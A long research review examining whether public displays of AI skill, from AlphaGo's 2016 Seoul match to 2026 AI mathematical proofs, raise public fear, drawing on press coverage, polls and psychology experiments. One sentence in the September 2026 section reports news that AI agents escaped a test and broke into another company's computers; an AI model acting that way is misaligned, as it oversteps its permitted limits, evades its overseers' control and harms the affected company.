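People used the phrase "AlphaGo shock" for several purposes besides describing fear. In *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, Maeng (2018) studied how experts and the media used it alongside "Fourth Industrial Revolution", another popular term, which the World Economic Forum had promoted shortly before the match. Maeng argues that both terms were vague enough to create a "strategic misunderstanding", which people used to build support for an AI-based society. An office worker worried about her job and an official seeking research money could both talk about the AlphaGo shock and seem to agree.

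*The AlphaGo shock*, a JoongAng Ilbo editorial printed in English by Korea JoongAng Daily, appeared on 16 March, the day after the last game. It predicted that AI would help or replace people in other fields sooner than most had thought. But its main complaint was that Korea had concentrated on hardware, especially memory chips, and neglected software. It called the shock an opportunity and asked for a long-term plan, with legal changes to speed up investment in research.

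The government announced its plan a day later. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* reported that President Park Geun-hye had promised to invest roughly $860 million in the country's AI industry by 2020. *Nature* gave the figure as $863 million. *South Korea Commits $863 Million To AI Research After AlphaGo 'Shock'*, a Slashdot post by schwit1, quotes *Nature* as reporting that the plan included a research centre run jointly by the state and companies such as Samsung, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor and Naver. It was not clear at first whether the money was new or the government had already set it aside for AI. If it was already set aside, the match may have changed the plan's timing and publicity more than its size.

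Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* quotes a *Nature* report that the match had caused both widespread concern in Korea about what AI could do and headlines about the country falling behind in an important growth industry. The president addressed the second concern, saying that AI could be "a blessing for human society" and that Korea was "ironically lucky" to have learned AI's importance before it was too late. She also announced a council to advise on making national research more productive.

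The plan therefore looks mainly like a response to the fear of falling behind. The measures that *Nature* described would produce more AI, faster, whereas a government that was chiefly afraid of AI would probably have emphasised safety research, regulation or help for people who lost their jobs. Concern about jobs could still have played some part, because a government might decide that a strong domestic industry was the best protection against foreign automation. But the spending alone does not show that Koreans were afraid of machines.

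The fear of falling behind was about losing sales and influence to foreign competitors, rather than about AI systems. It may have been reasonable. The South China Morning Post cited analysts who thought Korea's innovators were far behind and would struggle to keep up with China and the United States. The timing of the fear was less reasonable, since Korea was as weak in software in February 2016 as it was in March.

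### How the press elsewhere told the story

Google had many chances to shape the coverage. American Go E-Journal's *Humanity the winner at Deep Mind Challenge Match, Google Chief Says* (2016) describes hundreds of journalists attending the opening press conference in Seoul. Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told them that humanity would be the winner whatever the result. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, argues that the media relied heavily on the company's own publications and so repeated a story of superhuman ability. This coverage could have raised or lowered public fear, because a superhuman machine sounds alarming but Schmidt's message was reassuring.

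The tone of coverage also varied between countries. Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening, even though China followed the match intensely. Google Korea wrote that tens of millions of people in China watched live and that a hashtag about the match drew 200 million page views on the social network Sina Weibo. Heavy coverage is therefore not always frightening, so any test of social amplification has to measure tone as well as volume.

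Different ideas about Go may explain part of the contrast. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) notes that Confucians valued the game for building character and teaching calm in the face of loss. People who see Go that way have less to lose when a machine wins than people who see it as a test of intelligence. This is a guess, and it is hard to apply to Korea, where Go also has a long tradition and the headlines were darker. Korea's own champion had lost, which may have mattered more.

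The physicist Marcelo Gleiser, in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, complained of a "near-apocalyptic" tone in some Western coverage. He noted that Britain's Independent had called Lee the best human player in the world, when one ranking put him fifth. Overstating a player's rank makes a display of skill against him look more decisive than it was. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on contests between humans and AI, describes a calmer article in Wired, which acknowledged worries about job losses and hard-to-control technology but ended by presenting humans and machines as complementary.

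Reporters also used the match to ask much broader questions. Plaat recalls that AI researchers gave interviews on everything from the arrival of self-driving cars to the future of the human race, neither of which has much to do with Go. A newspaper reader could therefore have connected AlphaGo with human survival simply because both appeared in the same article, without inferring anything about the program's abilities.

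### Thirty years of the New York Times

Researchers need a longer record than the articles about a single match to tell whether press alarm was rising anyway. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) draws on more than 3 million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. Fast and Horvitz picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its attitude to the future of AI, from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

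Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout the period. Total coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009. Several themes changed as a share of all AI articles.

| Theme | Trend in its share of AI articles |
|---|---|
| Humans losing control of AI | More than tripled since the 1980s |
| AI taking jobs | Rose sharply in recent years |
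| AI making work easier | Became less common |
| AI lacking ethical judgement | Rose |
| AI improving health care | Rose |
| AI progressing too slowly | Peaked in 1988, then fell, with a recent upturn |

The rise in concern about loss of control is the result closest to existential fear. Fast and Horvitz illustrated this category for their workers with films in which machines turn on people. The total number of AI articles had also risen sharply since 2009, so regular readers in 2015 probably came across the idea far more often than a decade earlier, though the coverage was still mostly hopeful.

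Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, so this trend and the comparison with the 1980s rest on few articles. They counted a concern as present if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two votes would have removed those errors but missed about 40% of the genuine cases. Mistakes of this size could obscure the trend, but they would produce a false rise only if they became more common over time.

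To look for the trend outside the newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Concern about loss of control followed a similar path on Reddit. This makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to one newspaper's editors, although Reddit users may have been reacting to the same news stories.

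AlphaGo cannot have caused the increase, because the data end about two months after Lee's last game. The articles that Fast and Horvitz quote suggest that it came from prominent people expressing concern. In one from 2009, computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by progress discuss limits on research that could lead to a loss of control. Another, from 2015, explains why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried. Neither article was prompted by a contest between a human and a machine. Fast and Horvitz note that the 2009 rise in coverage followed both a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California, but they leave the cause open. Horvitz helped to lead the study behind that meeting, so he may be inclined to notice its influence.

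### Deep Blue and Watson

Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to an improved version in 1997. Plaat thinks the idea of a computer "smarter" than a human champion attracted as much attention then as it did in 2016. The day after the rematch began, the New York Times reported that pundits had already been calling the match another milestone in the "inexorable advance" of AI. In the late 1990s, chess was among the keywords most closely associated with the newspaper's articles on AI.

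The organisers seem to have worried more about boring people than about frightening them. Minocher draws on Hamilton's 2000 study of the rematch, which used the term "spectacular intelligence" for the status that a machine gains by performing well in front of an approving public. This public might have seen chess as a trivial use for an expensive computer, so IBM stressed other possible uses for the technology, including developing drugs, identifying DNA and managing nuclear arsenals. A company that feared public alarm would probably not have chosen nuclear arsenals as a selling point. By 2016, Google DeepMind was preparing for questions about AI and jobs.

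Kasparov reacted with both awe and suspicion. According to Digital Trends, one of Deep Blue's moves made him doubt his chances because he saw a superior intelligence behind it. In fact, the program had failed to find a useful move and had fallen back on a default. Despite his expertise, Kasparov overgeneralised by inferring deep understanding from a single move that happened to look profound. *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* recounts that he also accused IBM's engineers of cheating and later withdrew the charge. Any fear behind that accusation was of people, not the machine. Twenty years after the match, he wrote a book arguing that humans can learn from AI once they stop feeling threatened by it.

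Researchers disagree about how much the portrayal of these matches had changed by the time of AlphaGo. Minocher cites a 2019 comparison by Bory, who saw the 1997 match as a story of conflict between humans and an obscure, humanlike machine, and the 2016 match as one of fruitful cooperation with a more transparent and less humanlike one. Minocher objects that much of the AlphaGo coverage still pitted man against machine, and that DeepMind kept the system closed to the public and to Go players. The Korean headlines and the interviews in *Us vs. Them* support Minocher on this point, and Bory's description fits DeepMind's message better than it fits the reaction in Seoul.

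These sources contain fewer signs of alarm about Watson's 2011 win at *Jeopardy!*. In 2013, the New York Times mentioned the victory as a prelude to more useful work, helping doctors at the Cleveland Clinic make diagnoses. Fast and Horvitz quote the sentence as an example of growing hope for AI in health care. One sentence written two years later is weak evidence of the mood in 2011, and people who watched the programme may have felt differently.

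The long record offers a rough test of whether such contests increase press coverage. AI coverage began to rise steeply in late 2009, more than a year before Watson's win and twelve years after Deep Blue's. Fast and Horvitz link neither contest to the start of a lasting change in coverage or in concern about loss of control. But they worked with yearly totals, so they could easily have missed a scare that lasted only a few weeks.

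## Polls and online comments before and after AI milestones

If a display of skill frightens people, more of them should report fear after it than before. Polls can measure how many people are afraid better than interviews and newspaper articles can. But pollsters rarely ask the same question just before and just after an event, often because they don't know in advance that the event will matter. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare and that most surveys cover a single point in time. Such a survey can show how many people were afraid that week, but not whether a Go match or a new chatbot had frightened them.

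### What a before-and-after comparison needs

Pollsters have to keep the wording, the answer options and the way they reach people the same before and after an AI milestone, because a change in any of these can move the result more than the milestone does. They also need a poll from shortly before the milestone, and preferably several, in case concern was already rising.

The polls must be large enough too. Each has a margin of error, the range within which chance alone can easily move its result, and the difference between two polls carries the error of both. At the usual 95% level, the margin for the difference is:

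1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who gave a certain answer in each poll, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. Suppose 30% of 1,000 people say before a match that they are afraid of AI, and 34% of another 1,000 say so afterwards. The margin of error for the change is 4.1 points, so chance could explain the whole rise. Interviewing the same 1,000 people twice would reduce the margin, because most people's answers change little. If the correlation between the first and second answers is 0.7, the margin falls to about 2.2 points. But answering questions about AI may make people pay more attention to news about it.

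Even a real rise in fear after a match may have another cause. To isolate the match's effect, researchers need to compare people who watched it with people who did not. Suppose fear rises from 20 to 32% among viewers and from 20 to 27% among non-viewers. The match would then account for 5 of the 12 points, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is a big assumption, since people who watch a Go match are probably more interested in AI to begin with. The 5-point estimate would also be too low if news of the result raised fear among non-viewers. Another poll a few months later would show whether the fear had lasted.

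AlphaGo's 2016 match in Seoul would have suited a before-and-after study unusually well, because DeepMind announced it weeks ahead. The evidence from that year falls short of such a study in several ways.

### Korean comments during the match

The largest record of how Koreans reacted comes from comments under online news. Sang Won Lee, Chang Wook Choi and colleagues collected 171,454 comments from Naver, South Korea's leading web portal, for *Multi-Category Sentiment Analysis for Social Opinion Related to Artificial Intelligence on Social Media* (2018). They chose 11 events by finding the days in 2016 and 2017 when unusually many articles mentioned AI. Two of the events were the announcement of the AlphaGo match in January 2016 and the match itself. Most of the others were about products such as smart speakers, phones and translation software, so not all the comments are about AlphaGo.

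The researchers used a neural network to label each comment as happiness, anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise or neutral. In January, sadness and fear were rare, and the other emotions were about equally common. Happiness and anger rose during the match. The researchers saw many messages of support for Lee Sedol and linked the anger to AlphaGo's superhuman play. Fear remained uncommon across the events as a whole.

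These results suggest that commenters were supporting their own side and grew angry as it lost. That is closer to what social identity theory predicts than to the AI "phobia" described in Korean headlines. But the labels do not record what people were angry about, which might have been the program, Google or the terms of the match.

The network was also not very accurate. After training on 11,765 labelled texts, including social media posts and film scripts, it labelled 74% of another 2,945 correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the six wrong labels, it would have marked about 4% of comments as fearful even if nobody was afraid. Lee, Choi and colleagues give a full breakdown for one event, an October 2017 contest at the video game StarCraft between the professional Song Byung-gu and four AI programs. The network labelled 18 of 547 comments, or 3.3%, as fear, a share small enough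 that errors alone could produce it.

Such figures could miss a large amount of fear only if the network regularly overlooked it. This is possible, because it tended to mislabel satire as happiness, including comments that laughed at the programs' clumsy tactics in the StarCraft contest. It might have labeled a nervous joke about robots taking over the same way. Lee, Choi and colleagues suggest that sadness and fear were rare partly because people use comment sections for satire and cynicism.

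Commenters are not typical Koreans either, and the people who commented in March may not have been the same ones who commented in January. The study is evidence against the idea that the match filled Korean comment sections with open terror, but it provides little information about people who were worried and wrote nothing.

### British polls and Korean forecasts

On 18 March 2016, three days after the last game, YouGov (2016) asked 5,018 British adults whether they were more excited or afraid of the possibilities of AI. Respondents split almost evenly among the three options (31%, 32% and 37%), with about a third saying they were more afraid.

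The question began by telling respondents that a Google program had beaten "the world champion" at a game considered the most complex in the world. This overstated Lee's rank. It also meant that everyone had the defeat in mind when they answered, including people who had not previously heard of it, so their answers may differ from how they felt during the rest of that week. YouGov's January poll had asked a different question, so comparing the two polls cannot show whether opinion changed.

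In the British Science Association's survey from the week of the match, 36% feared that AI would destroy humanity. This survey is a better guide to opinion before the result, because pollsters need time to collect and process answers, so most respondents had probably replied before Lee lost. Existential fear was therefore already common in Britain, unless advance publicity for the match had caused it. Comparing the 36% with YouGov's figure would not show a trend, because fearing that AI will destroy humanity is much more specific than being more afraid than excited.

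In a study of forecasting, *Social networks and inference about unknown events*, Bae, Cha and colleagues (2017) followed the same 63 Seoul National University students through the match, asking them to predict the winner of each game. Most students expected Lee to win the first game, both among those who were more confident in him and among those who were less so. After he lost it, most students in both groups leaned towards AlphaGo.

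The students had clearly learned from a single game. This looks faster than the cautious revision Biswas and colleagues found in their experiment, but the two are hard to compare because a small change in belief can flip a prediction. A student who lowers her estimate of Lee's chance of winning from 55% to 45% now predicts that he will lose. The surprise also fits the idea that AlphaGo's win had high signal value, although surprised people are not necessarily frightened.

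Bae and colleagues also found that students whose friends mostly did not know one another predicted the first game more accurately than students with close-knit friends. One possible reason is that people in a close-knit circle keep hearing the same opinion. If so, a mistaken view of AI, whether alarmed or complacent, could last longer there. The study did not test this.

The method was better suited to measuring change than either British poll. The researchers texted the students a questionnaire after each game, including some questions about their emotional response. To be a good study of fear, it needed a larger sample, a repeated question about AI and a comparison group. With 63 people, any percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, and students at one of Korea's top universities are unlikely to represent the country.

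### American and British trends since 2021

The evidence is clearer from 2021 onwards, because the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, with 52% more concerned and 9% more excited. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition. Pew changed the wording slightly after that, but it treats the answers as one trend.

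Pew's polls in between show that most of the change came in 2023. The concerned share was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and when the December poll took place about two weeks later, many respondents had not yet tried it. Concern rose over the next eight months as ChatGPT spread.

People discovered what ChatGPT could do by using it, rather than by watching it beat a champion as AlphaGo had, and many could see at once how it might affect their own work. In the same months, prominent researchers signed open letters that called for a pause in AI development and warned of human extinction. Pew's polls cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of these warnings.

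The figures after 2023 count against the idea that each new display of AI skill adds to public fear. The concerned share was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023, although AI had become far more capable. A month before the 2026 poll, AI had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Few Americans may have heard about this, and it had no obvious bearing on daily life, which is what Pew asks about. People who were already concerned may also have become more concerned, which Pew's three answer options would not show.

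The trend also fits poorly with the prediction that fear falls as a technology becomes familiar. Quinnipiac University titled its March 2026 poll "Americans' AI use increases while views on it sour". AI may change too quickly to become familiar the way a chess program did, or familiarity may have taught people about real faults. The theory would also predict declining fear of a particular system, whereas these polls measure attitudes to AI in general.

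British surveys have asked more directly about feelings. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes a survey of more than 2,000 adults by the research company Public First, which had also run the survey the year before. Curiosity was the most common emotion in both years, but worry, anxiety and fear had all increased. So fear can grow for a year without becoming the main response, and a question that offers only excitement and concern would not show this.

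By April 2026, 41% of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI", including 14% who agreed strongly, according to *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026). This result cannot establish that fear rose after 2016, when about a third of those polled just after AlphaGo's win were more afraid than excited, because the questions were different. A person who was somewhat afraid and very excited would have chosen "excited" in 2016 but could have agreed with the 2026 statement. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them.

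Much of this concern was about work. In May 2026, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* reported that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that one in three British adults, and nearly half of those under 50, thought AI could put their own job at risk. These fears of a realistic threat grew alongside a weak labour market. The same analysis found that 54% of adults were worried about employment, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier. People who have seen colleagues lose their jobs can start worrying without an AI milestone such as a Go victory.

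### The warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). News had also spread that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers.

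None of these events was a contest with human experts, so the polls that followed help test a rival explanation of public fear, that people become afraid when insiders warn them or when AI misbehaves, rather than when it performs brilliantly. The test is imperfect because OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in the same month. But the warnings did reach the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

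Three pollsters had earlier figures for comparison. Reuters published the Reuters/Ipsos results in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a question from March, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* used figures going back to 2023.

| Answer | Earlier | September 2026 |
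|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% in August | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% in March | 53% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

Chance could explain the three-point rise since August to 39%, which Reuters described as a new high. The poll covered 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 4 points. Reuters and Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point rise.

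The Quinnipiac figure barely moved, and in the opposite direction. That does not rule out a rise in existential fear, because the question was about people's own daily lives, and someone who fears that AI could kill everyone may still find it useful. The same poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned. The poll came soon after the warnings, but a single poll cannot show that the warnings caused this concern.

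Much of this concern seems to predate the September warnings. In December 2025, nine months earlier, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Concern was already high in America too by June 2026, when Pew recorded its 52% figure.

The warnings could still plausibly have added to public worry about AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings. In America, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew on a poll from 18–21 September. The two American comparisons over a few months are too imprecise, or too far from the subject of the warnings, to rule out some effect.

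Displays of AI skill do not easily explain the split between liberals and conservatives. Over the same three years of AI progress, concern about the end of humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Political leaders and partisan media probably shaped how each side understood the news, as the theory of social amplification would predict. President Donald Trump, for example, opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

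The size of the political gap depends on the question. In the YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In a Politico poll that month, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Most people on both sides therefore accepted that the danger existed but differed more over how serious it was.

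In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. These fears pass the object test more easily than a fear of AlphaGo itself.

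Older images of AI persist. In October, Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quoted a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said, "People relate to that." He did not mention AI's achievements in games or mathematics. He is only one person, but his remark about the film is what the availability theory would predict.

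### How wording and recruitment change the answers

The polls of 2026 give very different impressions depending on the answers they offer. Roser compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In Pew's June survey, 37% did so and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm, and 34% expected more good. Quinnipiac's figure was higher mostly because its question pushed undecided people to take a side.

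The same thing happens with policy questions. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now so advanced that development should pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause evidently prefer a milder option when they are offered one.

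Some poll questions about extinction also require people to accept a stronger claim than others do. In December 2025, YouGov asked Britons about AI that "could eventually pose a threat to humanity". A person could agree while thinking of fake news, mass unemployment or a war centuries from now. On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked instead whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. This wording leaves much less room for interpretation, but it measures how likely people think extinction is, not how they feel about it.

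Headlines can present a judgement about risk as an emotion. In the Politico poll, more than 2,000 adults rated how likely AI was to destroy humanity. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw little or no risk. Landymore's headline called the majority "terrified", and a Common Dreams article, apparently about the same poll, was titled *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

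How pollsters find respondents also matters. Some start from random addresses or phone numbers, so that nearly everyone has a known chance of being chosen. Others use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, often for small rewards. These pollsters adjust the results to match the population by age, sex and similar traits, but this cannot fully correct for other differences between people who sign up and people who don't, or for respondents who click through a survey without reading it. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

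Careless answers distort a poll result most when few people sincerely hold the view being measured. If 5% of a panel answer at random, they hardly affect a figure near 50%, but they can easily double a figure of 2%. They are therefore more likely to distort the share of people who say they are almost certain that AI will destroy humanity than the share who are concerned about AI in general.

An opt-in panel can still be useful for measuring change. YouGov recruits volunteers, who may be more interested in technology than other people, or more worried about it. If that bias stays about the same, it largely cancels out when YouGov compares its own results from two dates. Comparing an opt-in poll from before an event with a random-sample poll from after it would be much riskier, because the change in method could produce a difference even if public opinion hadn't moved.

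All five surveys in Roser's comparison recruited people at random, and in each, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones, so wording and recruitment do not explain why Americans are negative about AI. But they can easily produce differences of 10 or 20 points between polls, which is more than any single display of skill is likely to cause.

### After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for 167 years. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician and broadcaster Kit Yates (2026) suggested that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", after AlphaGo's most famous move. As a display of skill, the proof is more like AlphaGo's match in Seoul than the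 September warnings are.

Three days later, though, Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described a panic among social media users that AI would next settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. A fast general method for solving such problems could break the encryption that protects bank accounts. These users may be as unusual as the gloomy Go fans of 2016, but they were worried about their money rather than about a program that proves theorems.

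On the same day, 23 November, YouGov asked Britons whether cancer specialists or a specialist AI program would be better at spotting early breast cancer on a scan. The question measured trust in AI's performance, not fear.

The autumn polls would make good baselines for measuring the proof's effect on public opinion. In early October, the Associated Press published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Ipsos polled Americans for ABC News and The Washington Post on 9–13 October and found that 17% thought AI was extremely bad for society and 2% thought it extremely good. If Ipsos asked the same panel that question again, it would have answers from before and after the proof.

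A rise would still be hard to attribute to the proof, because OpenAI had released hundreds of other solutions to open mathematical problems in October and the argument over slowing AI down continued through the autumn. Ipsos could narrow the possible causes by asking people whether they had heard of the proof. Far fewer people follow number theory than watched the match in Seoul, so the group that had not heard of the proof might be large enough to serve as a comparison.

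## Experiments on how people react to machines that outperform humans

Polls cannot easily show that a display of skill changed people's minds, because other events in the same weeks could also have changed them. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to learn about either the machine or something else. With enough participants, the groups start out much alike, so a clear difference in their later answers probably comes from what they read or watched.

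Most of these experiments measured identity threat, though, not fear of extinction. Someone can read about AI and decide that love matters more to being human than she had thought, without being frightened or considering whether AI could kill anyone. Some experiments also measured concern about jobs or safety. Very few researchers asked participants about catastrophe, and those who did used warnings or invented descriptions of AI, not a contest like the one in Seoul.

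Psychologists often express the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small gap, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Experiments in Seoul after the match

In a preliminary study for *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found that the human champion's defeat at Go threatened two qualities that people associate with humanity, rationality and refinement. Psychologists usually count both among the traits that separate humans from animals.

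Four further studies examined how people respond to such a loss. In three of them, the researchers prompted some participants to compare humans with machines and then asked about traits that Go does not test, such as emotional responsiveness. These participants were more inclined than a control group to call such traits uniquely human, or to rate humans above machines on them. The fourth study found that people who thought humans had become less distinctive in the threatened traits valued the other traits more as part of being human. Social identity theory predicts this response, and the UNIST columnist had reacted the same way.

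The results show a change in what people value, but the reason for it is less certain. The comparison may simply have reminded participants that humans respond emotionally and Go programs do not, but wounded pride would produce the same answers.

Wounded pride might also affect how well people think. Cha, Baek and colleagues tested this on 210 Korean undergraduates in *Combating Identity Threat of Machine* (2019). Each student read one of two news articles comparing rational intelligence in humans and machines, which presented the machines' progress as either very or only slightly threatening. The students then read what they believed was a survey of experts on human "cognitive openness". One version praised humans' openness and asked the students to explain why humans were superior in it. The other rated humans fairly poorly. All the students then attempted 30 logic problems, after being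 told that the researchers would compare their scores with those of an AI under development at the university.

Students who read the more threatening article gave an average rating of 4.59 out of 6 when asked whether the machine seemed to threaten human rationality. The others averaged 3.03, a gap of more than one standard deviation. But the choice of article had no visible effect on the logic test. The average score was about 24 out of 30, and the correlation between article and score was −0.02.

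Cha and colleagues found that students performed worse only when they took into account how threatening each student had rated the machine. Students who had not read the praise gave about half a correct answer fewer for each extra point on the six-point scale, while the rating made no difference among those who had read it. The researchers concluded that identity threat impairs performance and that affirming another human quality prevents this.

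That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The experiment randomized which article students read but not how they rated the threat, so students who were weaker at logic may have found a logical machine more threatening. The students who received no praise had also read an unflattering assessment of humans, which could have discouraged them, so the praise may not have relieved anything. The question about threat referred to the machine in the article, so a student could give a high rating because the article was alarming, without feeling alarmed.

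The published numbers also conflict. In one table, the average threat rating for all students is 4.99, which is higher than the average the text reports for either group. An overall average cannot be higher than both group averages, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that losing to a machine makes people think less well, and it does not show whether they fear machines.

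### Revaluing human traits

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University also got their idea from AlphaGo. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) recounts that they noticed people becoming defensive in discussions of such milestones and turning the conversation to what AI could not yet do. In 2023 they published five studies testing this, with 5,111 participants in all.

The researchers first had about 200 people rate how capable humans and AI were of 20 things. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for ten, including using logic, using language and remembering. It was large for the other ten, which included having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 800 other people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 things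 was to being human.

People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than did people who had read about trees. But they did not rate logic or language as less essential, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to. Readers apparently did not try to protect human pride by deciding that thinking was unimportant. In another of their experiments, a brief mention of progress in AI was enough to raise ratings of the distinctively human attributes.

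An article about trees is a weak comparison for one about AI because the two subjects differ in many ways besides the threat to human status, including how new they are and whether people expect them to write. Santoro and Monin used a separate study to check whether the effect came from thinking of any non-human thing as humanlike. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, used a closer comparison. It randomly assigned participants to one of several texts on technological risk or to a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. For AlphaGo, a good comparison would be a Go match between two human champions.

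The Stanford data also predate ChatGPT. In an essay for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin asked whether people who now routinely use such tools still feel threatened by progress in AI. Anyone repeating the studies would first have to sort the 20 attributes again, since people who talk to chatbots every day may think they have humour or a personality.

A machine may not have to outperform people to unsettle them. Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people the same slogans for public health campaigns, credited at random to an AI system or a human professional. Participants found the task less meaningful when they believed that AI had written the slogans. Superior skill cannot explain this, because the slogans were identical. Some of the gloom in Seoul may likewise have come from seeing a machine play Go well at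 all, not only from seeing it win.

*AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (Wang and Peng, 2023) reports that, among 806 Chinese adults surveyed, those with more practical experience of AI identified more with humankind, relative to their identification with other Chinese people. The link held among another 981 people after the researchers controlled for age, education, time spent abroad and perceived threats from AI. Wang and Peng believe that experience leads people to see AI as an outside group. But they did not assign anyone to use AI, so the link may instead arise because people who feel less attached to their own nation are quicker to try new technology.

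### Robots that claim to be better than people

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested the effect of robots' superiority over humans more directly. They showed 311 American adults a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some saw Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that closely resembles the engineer who built it. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is plainly a machine.

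The researchers also varied the script. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while others heard only that the robots could do these things. The viewers then rated robots in general.

| Video | Threat to jobs, resources and safety (1–7) | Threat to human identity (1–7) | Support for robotics research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
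| Android, better than humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO, better than humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| NAO, no comparison | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

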